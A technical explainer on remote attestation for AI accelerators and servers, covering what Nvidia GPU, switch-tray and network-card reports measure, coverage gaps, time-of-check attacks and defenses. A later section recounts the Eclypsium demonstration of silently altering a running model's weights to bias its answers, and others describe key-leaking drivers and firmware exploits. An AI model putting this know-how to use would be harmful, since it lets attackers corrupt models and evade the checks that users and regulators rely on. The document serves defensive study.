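### Graphcore and other accelerator makers

Graphcore's design put the root of trust in a separate microcontroller on the board. The microcontroller generated its own unique device secret (UDS) when it first started, so even Graphcore never knew it. Nvidia itself burns the identity key into the H100.

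If the maker doesn't know the secret, updates are harder because the maker can't work out the key that new firmware will produce. Graphcore solved this by giving the card a permanent identity key that didn't depend on the replaceable firmware. The card used this identity key to certify the new key, and a separate signed certificate listed the new firmware hash that verifiers should accept.

Graphcore also considered how a customer could trust the first bootloader, which nothing measures. It assumed that attackers might control the factory and install a counterfeit bootloader. It proposed putting a new secret in the genuine bootloader for each batch, then testing each finished board for that secret. Customers would then rely on the honesty of Graphcore, the chip's designer, rather than that of the factory.

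Because the root of trust was on a separate microcontroller, someone with physical access could tamper with the connections on the board and change the measurement of another controller's firmware before it reached the root of trust. Graphcore proposed moving the root of trust onto the IPU chip in later generations. It built the version with the separate microcontroller on a development board that wasn't for production, so that version is evidence of what an accelerator maker can do and explain publicly, not of what customers could buy.

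AMD, Google and Intel appear to have published no comparably detailed account of how their own AI accelerators derive attestation keys and measure their first firmware. Intel runs an attestation service that covers GPUs, but it forwards evidence from Nvidia GPUs to Nvidia's verifier, so customers learn nothing from it about Intel's accelerators. These companies' chips may still be well protected, but without such an account, a customer can't tell from public documents which code on them goes unmeasured or whether the maker can change that code after sale.

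## Code and settings that the GPU's report does not cover

In 2025, a user of Nvidia's developer forum compiled a modified version of the company's kernel driver, loaded it on a system with a Hopper GPU, and ran attestation. Verification still passed. The reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* explained that the "driver" reference values cover only the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. The user had assumed that they were hashes of the driver's own files.

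The modified driver presumably loaded the same firmware images as before, so the GPU reported the same hashes. The result was correct in that nobody had altered the GPU's firmware. This is one user's brief account, but it fits Nvidia's explanation. Gu and colleagues likewise collected genuine signed reports through a driver after adding their own code to it.

### What coverage means

Coverage is the set of code and settings whose change would alter a measurement that the verifier compares. Let M(x) be all the measurements, on any device in the machine, that depend on an item x. Let A be the measurements that the verifier actually compares with reference values. Then:

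x is covered ⇔ M(x) and A have at least one measurement in common

An item can be outside the coverage for three reasons, and each has a different remedy:

| Reason | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No device measures the item | A model's weights in GPU memory | Add a measurement, usually in software on the CPU |
| A device measures it, but the maker publishes no reference value | Rollback counters on a BlueField-3 network card | Record the value on a known good device and compare later ones with it |
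| Another device measures it, but nobody requests that device's report | Firmware of the server's management controller | Request and check the other report |

The kernel driver can belong in the first row or the last, depending on whether the customer's virtual machine measures its own software. If it doesn't, no device has a hash of the driver. If it does, the hash exists, but a verifier that checks only the GPU doesn't receive it.

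A verifier can sometimes detect a change to a measured item that has no reference value of its own. For example, a version number may have no reference value, but if it is part of a firmware file whose hash the verifier compares, changing the number still causes a mismatch.

### What a modified driver could do

The driver is an important omission because it handles the customer's encryption keys. When a GPU in confidential mode starts, the driver opens an SPDM session with the GPU System Processor (GSP), and the two agree on a master secret from which they derive all the keys that protect traffic between the confidential VM and the GPU. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys: six for the GSP, six for the SEC2 security processor and 32 for the copy engines, which move data into and out of GPU memory. Each of the eight copy engines needs four keys, with separate ones for each direction and for kernel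 and ordinary programs.

A malicious driver could leak that secret to someone who controls the host, who could then decrypt the traffic. The GPU's firmware would be unmodified, the encryption would work as designed, and the attestation report would match.

The driver also passes the GPU's report to the verifier. The signature protects the hashes on the way, but if the verifier runs in the same VM, a malicious driver has enough privileges to change the verdict instead. Using a verifier on another machine avoids this, though it doesn't protect the keys.

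Gu and colleagues therefore conclude that any compromise of the confidential VM effectively undermines the GPU's protection too. They cite many published flaws in AMD's and Intel's technology for such VMs, so this is a practical concern.

The risk also depends on who might want to modify the driver. A cloud operator can't read or alter the VM's memory if the CPU's protection works, but may be able to alter the driver on the disk the VM starts from. A regulator checking an AI developer has a harder problem, because the developer owns the VM and can compile any driver it likes.

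### Checking the driver from the CPU side

Google Cloud advises customers to turn on Secure Boot when they create a confidential VM. The VM then loads only GPU drivers signed by the Linux distribution. This should have blocked the forum user's home-made driver, unless the user had set the machine to trust another signing key.

The GPU signs its report with a key that the driver never has, but the encrypted session is only as trustworthy as the driver that sets it up. Google's description of the official driver as the root of trust for attesting the GPU is therefore fair for the session but an overstatement for a report verified on another machine.

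Secure Boot has the limits described earlier, so a remote customer also needs measurements of the VM. On Google Cloud, the coverage of those measurements depends on what signs them:

| What signs the report | What the report covers |
|---|---|
| Google's virtual TPM | Boot loader activity and the integrity of the kernel |
| AMD's secure processor, for SEV-SNP | The hardware and firmware environment |
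| Intel's TDX module | The hardware and firmware environment, with the rest of the boot chain in additional registers |

On an AMD machine, the hardware-signed report does not cover the kernel. Evidence about the kernel comes from the virtual TPM, which is software that Google manages, so a customer who chose confidential computing to avoid trusting Google still has to trust Google for this step. On an Intel machine, the processor's registers can cover the whole boot chain, and customers can add measurements of their own programs to the last register.

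A measured kernel doesn't necessarily include the GPU driver. For its test of the boot measurements, CENSUS combined the Linux kernel, a small start-up file system and the kernel's command line into a single file, whose measurement it could reproduce. For its GPU machines, it wrote a script that installed the drivers and libraries when a VM first started. A driver installed this way is not part of the kernel file, so the file's hash is the same whichever driver the script installs.

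The forum user suggested two Linux features that could close this gap, dm-verity and IMA. The first protects a read-only disk with a tree of hashes. It hashes every block of the disk, then hashes groups of those hashes, and so on until a single root hash remains. When the kernel reads a block, it recomputes the hashes between that block and the root and rejects the block if they don't match.

The toy hash used earlier, the remainder after division by 97, shows how this works. Take a disk with four blocks: 41, 58, 70 and 12. Each is smaller than 97 and is therefore its own hash. Now suppose that the third block contains part of the driver, and someone changes it from 70 to 71:

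| Step | Original disk | Altered disk |
|---|---|---|
| Join blocks 1 and 2 | 4158 leaves 84 | 4158 leaves 84 |
| Join blocks 3 and 4 | 7012 leaves 28 | 7112 leaves 31 |
| Join the two results | 8428 leaves 86 | 8431 leaves 89 |

The root hash is no longer 86, so the kernel rejects the block. An attacker could give the kernel the new root hash, 89, but the kernel normally receives the root hash through its command line, which is part of the measured file in an image like the one CENSUS built. Changing the root hash would therefore change a measurement that the CPU signs, so a single register can cover every file on the disk, including the driver.

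The disadvantage is that nobody can update the disk in place, so each new driver needs a new disk image and a new reference value. Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) suits a disk that changes. It hashes individual files as the machine uses them and extends a TPM register with each hash. But the verifier then needs an expected hash for every file, and ordinary system updates can cause false alarms, as happened in the Keylime experiment.

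According to the forum reply, the VM image also contains the GPU's firmware files, so its measurement presumably covers them. If so, the CPU's report covers each firmware file as it was on the disk, in addition to the GPU's report on the firmware as loaded, and someone who altered a file would have to get past both checks.

### Combining the CPU and GPU reports

To rely on the whole system, a customer needs a matching report from the CPU as well as the GPU. The CPU's report should come first, because it is the evidence that the software in the VM can be trusted to handle the GPU's report.

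Intel's report has a 64-byte field that the VM can fill with data of its choice, often a nonce or a hash of session data. The VM could use 48 of those bytes for a SHA-384 hash of the GPU's report, leaving 16 for other data. Intel's signature would then cover the hash, so an attacker could not later substitute a different GPU report without causing a mismatch. This assumes that the VM collected the original report from the right GPU.

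Matching hashes are also not enough on the CPU side, because a VM with the right kernel could pass a hash check while someone was debugging it. Intel's verification service reports whether the VM allows debugging and whether the processor's security updates are current. CENSUS advises customers to examine the measurements and other fields themselves rather than rely only on the service's overall result.

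### The model and program running on the GPU

In *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*, another forum user asked whether the GPU's report could identify the process, container or model that was running at a given time. Nvidia's general descriptions of the measurements list items such as firmware and hardware settings, but no customer software.

Nvidia publishes its reference values for each driver and VBIOS version, without knowing what customers will run. A measurement that changed with the customer's model could not reliably match one of those values. So although one of Nvidia's categories is "runtime states and configurations", either the GPU doesn't measure the model or the verifier doesn't compare that measurement. Two H100s can therefore return the same measurements while one runs a model that a regulator has approved and the other runs a stolen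 one.

The VM can supply the missing evidence. Before it loads a model, its software can hash the model file and the container with the program, and extend Intel's last runtime register with the results. The argument that a particular model is on the GPU then has several steps:

1. The CPU's report shows that the VM started with approved software.
2. That software hashed the model file and recorded the hash.
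3. An approved driver sent the model to the GPU over the encrypted session.
4. The GPU's report shows that the GPU started with approved firmware.

The GPU's report supports only the last step. A regulator could use a hash to confirm that the model was the one it had examined earlier, without receiving another copy. The regulator would also need to know that the approved software couldn't load a second model without recording it. That depends on how the software works, which can't be determined from Nvidia's reference values.

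### GPU settings and exposed registers

The report also omits at least one setting of the GPU itself. CENSUS noted that the report does not reflect whether the GPU is in its "ready" state, so a matching report can't show whether someone has already released the GPU for use.

When Gu and colleagues scanned a GPU in confidential mode, 1,042 register positions, about 0.02% of the total, still returned values. It is harder to tell whether the report covers these. Nvidia says that some registers stay accessible for essential management tasks, so some exposure is intentional.

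At least 1,042 registers are readable. The firewall returns zero for a hidden register, so the scan can't distinguish hidden registers from readable ones that contain zero.

An exposed register matters most if the host can write to it and no measurement includes its value. An unmeasured register that relaxed a security setting would be serious, while one that only displays the temperature would be harmless. Gu and colleagues ask Nvidia to explain what the exposed registers do and why the host needs them, but they don't report that anyone could exploit one.

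Gu and colleagues found a more definite weakness in the commands that the driver sends to the GSP. The driver encrypts the contents of each command, but most of the accompanying information stays unencrypted in memory that the host can access. This includes the pointers that track positions in the command queue. A malicious host could change these pointers to reorder, repeat or drop commands. This wouldn't cause a mismatch, because the firmware itself stays unmodified. They reported their findings to Nvidia and recommend encrypting the accompanying information too.

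### The other processors in an AI server

An AI server contains many processors besides the CPU and GPU, and an attacker can modify their firmware as well. One of the most powerful is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that lets administrators change settings, monitor the hardware and install firmware even when the server is off. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 vulnerabilities that the company's security researchers found in BMC firmware used in data centers. The researchers built working exploits for nine of them. The article warns that a compromised BMC can give an attacker lasting, hidden access to an entire fleet of machines.

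The GPU's report contains no measurement of the BMC. Nvidia's rack systems do measure it, but other chips sign the result. The GB200 NVL rack is a well-documented example. Its GPUs communicate through separate switch trays, and Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* lists what each tray can attest:

| Firmware or settings | What signs the report | Available through the BMC |
|---|---|---|
| BMC firmware | The BMC's external root of trust | Yes |
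| Configuration of an FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable circuits | The FPGA's external root of trust | Yes |
| Start-up firmware (UEFI) of the tray's CPU | The CPU's external root of trust | Yes |
| Firmware of the two NVLink switch chips | An external root of trust for each chip | Yes |
| Boot loaders of the tray's operating system, and UEFI settings | A TPM | No |

A verifier therefore needs six signed reports for a single tray. The BMC collects five of them and serves them over its own network port. The TPM's report is available only through the tray's operating system, on a different port. An operator who asks the BMC for a list of components to attest gets five entries, with no indication that a sixth report exists.

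The BMC also delivers the report on its own firmware, but it can't alter that report undetected because a separate chip signs it. To detect a replayed report, the operator has to supply the nonce. The nonce is optional in the operating system's interface, and the BMC generates one if the operator leaves it out. A compromised BMC might then present an old report with its old nonce, and the operator would have no nonce of their own to compare it with.

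Checking the reports also requires the right reference files. Nvidia distributes the tray's firmware in three packages, each with its own set of reference values. Nvidia says that the BMC package always includes an FPGA image, and that operators normally have to update the BMC and FPGA firmware together for the reference values to match.

### Which switch-tray measurements have reference values

Nvidia doesn't publish what each index in the GPU's report means, but it does so for the tray's external roots of trust. Nvidia's *eRoT Measurements* lists 64 indices, for firmware from version 01.04.0009.0000 onwards. Of these, 28 have reference values, 12 contain information but have none, and 24 are unused. Some examples show where the company draws the line:

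| Index | What it records | Reference value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Hash of the firmware that the root of trust is running | Yes |
| 9 and 10 | Hashes of the two stored copies of the component's firmware | Yes |
| 16 | Hash of the fuses that block old component firmware | Yes |
| 26 | Serial number of the root of trust | No |
| 35 | Which stored copy the component started from | No |
| 36 | Version number of the component's active firmware | No |
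| 43 | Boot status of the component | No |
| 51 | Whether a debug token is installed or has ever been, and how often | Yes |
| 62 | Hash of the firmware that the component started | Yes |

Most of the omissions are harmless. A serial number differs on every device, so no single published value could match them all. The version number and the choice of copy matter little because index 62 covers the firmware that actually started. Omitting boot status is riskier, because a verifier that follows Nvidia's instructions and ignores index 43 might overlook a component that had the right firmware but didn't start properly.

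Indices 9 and 10 extend coverage to firmware that isn't running. If someone altered the spare copy, the verifier could detect the change before the component fell back on it. After an update, though, the device needs a few minutes to copy the new firmware over the old spare. The reference values apply only when both copies are identical, so a tray with no fault can fail attestation during those minutes.

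The GPU's report also has 64 records. If they were divided the same way, the verifier would ignore 36 of them. The GPU is a different device with a different reference format, so this is only an indication of how much the total could overstate the coverage.

### The switch tray's boot loader

The tray's TPM is a more worrying example. A TPM stores its running hashes in numbered registers called PCRs. For this TPM, Nvidia (2025) lists reference values for two of them: PCR 0, which covers the CPU's start-up firmware, and PCR 7, which covers the Secure Boot policy. It lists none for PCRs 1 to 6, including PCR 4, which records the boot loaders that start the operating system.

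If someone replaced a boot loader, the TPM would record the change and sign the new value, but a verifier using only Nvidia's reference values would have nothing to compare it with. PCR 7 offers indirect protection, because Secure Boot, when on, should block a boot loader without a valid signature, and changing the list of trusted keys to allow it would change PCR 7. This doesn't help against an older boot loader that has a valid signature and a known flaw.

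Nvidia's *TPM Reference Measurements* explains that the company publishes only values that stay the same across machines and configurations. PCR 4 might vary even when the boot loaders are identical, because it can also record attempts to start from different devices. Operators with many similar trays could still install one tray from a trusted source, record its PCR 4, and investigate any other tray whose value differed. This method fails if the first tray was already compromised or had an unusual configuration.

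### Network cards

Network cards carry models and customer data between servers, and some contain processors that run a complete operating system of their own. Nvidia lists SPDM attestation for its ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 cards, the BlueField-3 and the NVLink 6 switch chip. The tables for three of the cards differ noticeably:

| Card | Measurements with reference values | Measurements without |
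|---|---|---|
| ConnectX-7 | Hashes of four successive levels of boot firmware | None listed |
| ConnectX-9 | Hashes of firmware and firmware settings, and the status of debug tokens | Hashes of the hardware configuration, and the minimum security versions |
| BlueField-3 | Hashes of three firmware images | Hashes of rollback counters and security configuration |

A debug token is a signed file that unlocks debugging functions. According to Nvidia, the reference value for the ConnectX-9's debug entry has every bit clear, so a card fails attestation if anyone has applied a debug token since the last reset, even if the token is no longer in use. Nvidia's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* also lists reference values for hashes of firmware and firmware settings, so the newest switch chips don't depend entirely on an external root of trust for attestation.

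On the BlueField-3, only five of the 11 indices have reference values. The other six are hashes of rollback counters, which block old firmware, and of security settings. Nvidia probably omits these six because they are all what it calls "instance-based", meaning that they can differ from card to card, so a single published hash could not match every card. Nvidia also states that its reference files include only measurements that affect the security of the device, but that does not easily explain the omission, because the omitted values include "security configuration".

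The gap is limited because the verifier still compares the hashes of the firmware images. An attacker who had reset a rollback counter could not run old firmware without causing a mismatch, provided that the operator had stopped accepting the old version. However, the verifier can't detect that the card would now accept old firmware if someone loaded it later.

The ConnectX-9 reports its minimum security versions as plain numbers, so an operator can apply a rule such as "at least 7" without a reference value from Nvidia. The BlueField-3 reports only a hash of its counters. The operator can save each card's hash and look for changes, but can't tell from a new hash whether a legitimate update raised a counter or something else happened.

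### The Nvidia and Eclypsium demonstration

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published research with Nvidia on attacking a model through the machine that runs it. According to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), the research aimed to show how compromising the machine could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it.

A Taiwanese news report, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), describes how Eclypsium researchers remotely altered a model's weights to raise the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. An altered model also advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium said such an attack takes less than a minute and users would notice nothing. The researchers used Nvidia's platform, but Eclypsium said other hardware is vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

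Attackers can enter through parts of the system other than the GPU. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, calls the host machine the easiest target. The research also lists memory controllers, management processors and input/output devices as parts of the system that control a running model. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure and turn chatbots* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's warning that a component with enough privileges can alter the model after the normal checks.

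The target was the model's weights. The reference values for GPU attestation can't depend on a customer's model, so changing the weights alone would not cause a measurement mismatch. Hashing the model file beforehand wouldn't detect the change either, because the file on disk would still be correct.

Eclypsium sells a product that scans the firmware of GPU servers for tampering, so alarming results are good for its business. Nvidia, which took part, has less reason to exaggerate weaknesses on its own platform. According to 何, two independent hardware security experts also endorsed the findings. The demonstration is good evidence of what an attacker with deep access could do, but weaker evidence of how easily anyone could get that access, and the figure of less than a minute presumably doesn't include the time needed to get it.

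Nvidia's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block these routes. In confidential mode, a firewall does block the host from the GPU's protected memory. This should stop a compromised BMC or host operating system from rewriting weights there, as long as the firewall works. It would not stop a malicious driver inside the confidential VM, because the GPU accepts that driver's commands as the customer's own.

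## Changes made after the measurement was taken

Firmware can change after it is hashed, as the model weights did in the Eclypsium demonstration. A GPU may run its firmware for weeks after hashing it, and the hash doesn't change if someone alters the running copy.

This is a TOCTOU gap, short for "time of check to time of use": an interval in which something already checked can change before it is used. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, counts attacks on such gaps among the most common attacks on remote attestation. For an accelerator, the gap has three parts:

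| Interval | Begins when the GPU | Ends when the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Hash to load | Hashes a firmware image | Starts running it |
| Boot to report | Starts running the image | Signs a report |
| Report to use | Signs the report | Finishes handling the data |

Suppose a GPU hashes its firmware on Monday at 9:00 and starts it moments later. A verifier requests a report on Friday at 15:00, a key server then releases a model, and the job runs until Sunday afternoon. A fraction of a second passes between hashing and loading the firmware, more than four days between boot and the report, and about two days between the report and the end of the job. If the GPU measured its firmware only on Monday, a matching report on Friday is evidence only about the firmware it had on Monday.

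### Hashing and running the same copy

Firmware usually moves before it runs, for example from flash or system memory into the GPU. If the chip hashes an image where it is stored and then reads it a second time to load it, someone who controls the storage can supply the approved image for the first read and an altered one for the second. The hash then matches the approved image even though the chip runs the altered one. In 2019, Peter Bosch and Trammell Hudson demonstrated this kind of flaw in Intel Boot Guard, which checks a PC's start-up firmware.

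The chip can prevent such changes by copying the image once into memory that only the chip can write to, then hashing and running that copy. If the chip hashes the image before copying it, the host can swap the image between the two steps. If the host can write to the copy, it can alter the copy after the chip hashes it.

Nvidia's H100 appears to follow the safe order. In the boot sequence that Gu and colleagues describe, the GPU copies the first-stage image for the GPU System Processor (GSP), and later the main image, out of unprotected system memory before checking each one. The host can still overwrite the originals after that, but the GPU no longer uses them.

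This account has two gaps. It describes the signature check, but an outsider can't see whether the GPU measures the same copy for its attestation report. That would be the natural design, though Gu and colleagues don't report testing it by swapping an image. The copy also needs protection from the host. Outside confidential mode the firewall is off, so the firmware is safe only if the GPU separately locks the memory that holds it.

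### A new report can contain an old measurement

As noted earlier, a nonce dates only the signature. Suppose someone alters the running firmware on Wednesday. On Friday the verifier sends a nonce it has never used before. The GPU adds Monday's stored hash and signs both. In simplified form, with F(t) for the firmware at time t, the verifier receives:

signature over (Friday's nonce ∥ hash(F(Monday)))

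The signature is valid, the nonce is right and the hash matches its reference value. But the verifier needed hash(F(Friday)), which differs.

A device can avoid this by including the nonce in the hash of the firmware as well as in the signature. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) describes small devices that work this way. On each request, the device uses a secret key to compute an authentication code over the verifier's nonce followed by the device's entire program memory. In the toy hash used earlier, the remainder after division by 97, putting nonce 31 before firmware 41 gives 3141, which hashes to 37. Nonce 77 gives 7741, which hashes to 78. The device can't compute the answer before it knows the nonce, so it has to read the firmware again each time.

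This method would be awkward for Nvidia's customers. To calculate the expected answer, the verifier needs the firmware itself and the exact range of bytes that the device hashes. Nvidia publishes only finished hashes, so customers would have to ask Nvidia for the answer.

Reading memory again also helps only if the altered firmware can't control the measuring code.

### SPDM's rules on fresh measurements

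SPDM, the standard that Nvidia's GPUs use to return measurements, doesn't require a device to measure itself again for each request. When a device lists its capabilities at the start of a connection, one bit shows how it handles this. DMTF calls the bit MEAS_FRESH_CAP:

- **If the bit is 1**, the device must be able to recompute all its measurements without a reset, and must always return fresh ones.
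- **If the bit is 0**, the device may return measurements that it computed during its last reset.

A verifier that needs fresh measurements from a device whose bit is 0 must have the device reset before requesting them again. DMTF does not specify how to reset the device. In a cloud, the reset may well be controlled by the host, which a confidential-computing customer is trying not to trust.

Another rule covers changes that occur while the verifier is still collecting measurements. As described earlier, a verifier can send several requests and have the device sign the whole log at the end. Suppose it reads 64 measurements one at a time, and the device changes a setting recorded at index 3 after the verifier has reached index 10. The signed log then contains an outdated value at index 3. For this case, the signed response has a two-bit "content changed" field:

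| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 00 | The device doesn't detect such changes, or the message is unsigned |
| 01 | At least one measurement in the log has changed since the device sent it |
| 10 | The device detected no change |
| 11 | Reserved |

If the verifier receives 01, it can request the measurements again. A device that can't detect changes also returns 00, so the verifier shouldn't read 00 as "no change". Even 10 covers only the period since the first request in the log, which is usually much shorter than the time since start-up.

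Some devices accept an update while running but don't apply it until later. A verifier can set a bit called NewMeasurementRequested to request the measurements as they will be once the update takes effect. An operator can then compare the new firmware's measurements with their reference values before activating it. The verifier has to keep track of which values it requested, because a match on the pending values doesn't show that the firmware now running is acceptable. If there is no pending update, the device returns the current values whether or not the bit is set.

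An update can also take effect without a restart. If it changes measured code or configuration, the device must ignore further requests outside an encrypted session, or answer them with an error, until the verifier starts the connection over. The verifier shouldn't mistake this error for an attack. Inside a session, the device follows a policy that the verifier chose when opening it.

These rules handle legitimate changes on an uncompromised device well, but they protect much less against an attacker. The device's own firmware sets the "content changed" field and raises the error, and an attacker who had secretly altered the running firmware would have no reason to trigger either.

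### What Nvidia's devices declare

Nvidia lists three SPDM capabilities for its network devices: certificates, challenges and signed measurements. The list does not include MEAS_FRESH_CAP. If the list is complete, these devices may return hashes from their last reset, and an operator who needs fresh hashes has to reset the device first.

It is unclear how Nvidia's GPUs set the freshness bit. When Nvidia's open-source driver connects to a GPU, it compares the connection's attributes with expected values and ends the attempt if they differ. These checks might include the freshness bit. An operator could find the bit's value by adding code to the driver to record the GPU's capabilities response, much as Gu and colleagues did to record other messages.

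Indirect evidence suggests that most of the GPU's hashes date from start-up. Nvidia's engineer described registers that the GPU fills as it boots and reads back when a verifier requests a report. This fits a user's account in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, in which the management library passes the request to the driver, and the driver asks the GSP for signed measurements without any reset. But one of Nvidia's measurement categories is "runtime states and configurations", so the GPU may read some settings when it receives the request. Until Nvidia clarifies this, a cautious verifier should treat every firmware hash from a GPU as a boot-time hash.

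The encrypted session between the driver and GPU doesn't detect these later changes. SPDM lets a device include a summary of its measurements when a session opens, but Nvidia's driver doesn't request one. The driver and GPU can then exchange regular "heartbeat" messages to show that the session is still active, but altered firmware that still has the session keys could send these too.

### Checking again during a job

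A verifier can repeat the check while a job runs. The benefit depends entirely on whether the GPU measures its firmware again each time.

Suppose it does, and the verifier checks every 24 hours. An attacker alters the firmware at a random time, leaves it altered for two hours, and then restores it. The verifier detects the change only if a check falls within those two hours. Whatever the time of the daily check, the chance of that is 2/24, or about 8%. More generally, for a change of length d and checks at intervals of T:

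chance of detection = d/T, or 1 if d is at least T

| Time between checks | Two-hour change | Five-minute change |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 8% | 0.3% |
| 6 hours | 33% | 1.4% |
| 2 hours | 100% | 4% |
| 10 minutes | 100% | 50% |
| Any interval, boot-time hashes only | 0% | 0% |

The last row would be the same even if the verifier checked every second, because each report would contain the same hash from start-up. Hourly reports from such a GPU only confirm that it can still sign, though an operator who requests them might reasonably believe that they would reveal changes to the firmware.

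An attacker who has to make repeated changes is easier to detect, unless they can time the changes to avoid the checks. If they make a two-hour change once a day at an independent random time, the chance of escaping 30 daily checks is (22/24)³⁰, or about 7%. But if the check always takes place at noon, they can make the change at 12:05 and reverse it by 14:05 every day without being detected.

Requesting measurements at unpredictable times helps against an attacker who has to plan ahead, but De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon point out that malware can still erase itself when a request arrives. On a GPU, the request passes through the driver and the GSP, so malicious code in either could have time to restore whatever the GPU was about to measure.

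### Exploiting signed firmware while it runs

An attacker doesn't have to replace any firmware before start-up. Genuine firmware may have a flaw that lets specially prepared input take control of it after the GPU has hashed it and checked its signature. Both checks were correct when the GPU made them. The attacker may then alter the code in memory, or leave the code alone and change only its data or the order in which existing instructions run:

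| What the attacker changes while the GPU runs | Boot-time hash | New hash of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Code, and leaves it altered | Match | Mismatch |
| Code, but restores it before the check | Match | Match |
| Only data, or the order of existing instructions | Match | Match |

In the table, uncompromised code is assumed to take the new hash. Even under that assumption, measuring again detects only one of the three cases. To detect the last case, a verifier would need evidence of the path the program took through its code. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon describe systems for small devices that record this path, but those systems still need an ordinary hash to show that nobody has removed the recording instructions.

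Two recent cases show that people can defeat restrictions in Nvidia's firmware on cards they own. *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026), a September conference talk, describes unlocking the CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency-mining version of the A100 with severely restricted performance. The unlock raised the card's usable memory from 8 or 10 GB to 64 GB and gave it the full computing speed of 200 trillion operations per second. The researchers first tried different firmware versions and found that the VBIOS imposed the limits, rather than fuses or defects in the chip. They then exploited a flaw in a firmware module that Nvidia had signed. A hash of that module taken as it loaded would have matched the expected value.

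In October, Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* that hobbyists had used a firmware exploit to remove a speed limit from three generations of GeForce gaming cards. Nvidia had set one type of AI arithmetic on these cards to run at half speed. Removing the limit doubles the RTX 4090's peak rate for this arithmetic and makes matrix calculations on the RTX 3090 Ti up to 80% faster. Real programs gain much less, and chatbots produce text at about the same speed because memory bandwidth limits them.

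Neither project tested Hopper-style attestation. The mining card belongs to the Ampere generation, and the reply in *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?* describes SPDM attestation as "effectively just Hopper" at the time. So the two cases don't show whether a Hopper GPU has a comparable flaw, or what its attestation report would contain after an exploit. They are good evidence that signed Nvidia firmware can have exploitable flaws, and that skilled owners will look for them when the reward is a much faster card. A regulator who relied on a performance limit in firmware would face owners with the same incentive.

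### Malware that keeps the old attestation key

A lasting firmware change can go undetected even after a restart, when the device measures its firmware again. *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (Hristozov, Wettermann and Huber, 2022) demonstrates this on a small Bluetooth microcontroller with DICE, the scheme that derives a device's keys from its secret and its firmware. The researchers took control of the application firmware over a wireless network, copied the current attestation key and installed malware in flash. After each restart, DICE derived a different key because the firmware had changed, but the malware signed with the copied key. The verifier did not detect the change because that key was valid for the approved firmware.

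In the earlier toy example, the device's first secret was 48, and a second stage of 58 turned it into 08. If malware changes the second stage to 59, the device derives 09 at the next start. But a program that has saved 08 can keep using it, because 08 is still the correct secret for the approved firmware.

The experiment needed favourable conditions. The researchers planted the flaw themselves, and the application could read the attestation key directly. Small microcontrollers also tend to have weak defences. Hristozov and colleagues cite a survey of 20 operating systems for such devices, of which only three could stop data from running as code, only one could detect a common kind of memory overflow, and none randomized where programs sit in memory.

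An H100 should be harder to attack this way. According to Nvidia's engineer, a separate partition of the GSP signs the reports, so an attacker who took over another part of the firmware might not reach the key. Secure boot, which Hristozov and colleagues recommend as a countermeasure, should also reject altered firmware at the next start. But the H100 derives its attestation key from a fused secret and firmware measurements, so it may well derive the same key each time it starts the same firmware. If so, a stolen key would remain useful until the firmware changed.

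A firmware update replaces the key, as described earlier. The researchers also suggest that the device add another input when it derives the key, such as a number that increases at every start. In the toy example, joining 48, 58 and the start number 01 gives 485801, which leaves a remainder of 25, while start number 02 leaves 26. However, the device then needs a new certificate for each new key, and the verifier needs the current start number so that it can reject the old key.

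### Forcing a reset

The simplest remedy is to reset the GPU and then attest it immediately before a sensitive job. This shortens the time between boot and report from weeks to moments. The reset should also remove code that exists only in the GPU's temporary memory. If firmware in flash has been altered, it should cause a mismatch when the GPU measures it again.

However, a reset destroys evidence of tampering. If someone altered the running firmware on Wednesday and the operator resets the GPU on Friday, the new report matches and nobody learns of the change. The reset protects Friday's job, but the operator gets no warning that data the GPU handled on Thursday may have been exposed.

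Resetting a GPU also interrupts work. If resetting it, attesting it and reloading the model takes ten minutes, doing so once a day uses 0.7% of the GPU's time, and doing so every two hours uses about 8%. In a training run where thousands of GPUs depend on one another, resetting one may hold up the rest.

The verifier needs evidence that the reset took place, because a dishonest host could falsely claim to have done it. A signed count of resets would provide that evidence if the device kept one that its ordinary firmware could not change. The end of the GPU's encrypted session is not enough, because under SPDM a plain request to restart the connection ends the session just as a reset does. An unchanged attestation key doesn't show whether a reset happened either, if the GPU derives the same key at each start.

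### Measuring again while the firmware runs

A device could instead hash its running firmware at intervals, store the results and report them all later. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon calculated what this would cost on a microcontroller if the aim were to detect every temporary change. The device would have to measure itself again before the fastest possible malware could arrive, do its work and leave. If that takes C_adv processor cycles and each measurement takes C_RA, the share of time left for useful work is:

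U < C_adv / (C_adv + C_RA)

On one chip, hashing 4 kilobytes of memory takes 3.6 million cycles, or about half a second. If malware needs a million cycles, the share of the chip's time left for useful work (U) would be less than 1/4.6, or about 22%, and the chip would spend the rest measuring itself. Faster malware would leave even less time for useful work.

The percentage doesn't apply to a GPU, which has much more firmware but also far faster processors. Measuring a GPU more often still detects shorter-lived changes but takes more time from other work. An operator who only wanted to detect changes lasting an hour or more could measure once an hour, with little time lost from other work.

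A running program is also harder to hash reliably than a stored file. Malware could escape detection by moving from memory the device hasn't hashed yet to memory it has already hashed. The device can prevent this by stopping other software or locking the memory until the hash is finished, but a pause might be unacceptable for a processor that regulates power. One compromise is to hash the memory in blocks, in random order, and let other software run between blocks. Malware then has some chance of guessing a safe place to hide, but the operator can make its chance of escaping every round as small as they like by repeating the procedure.

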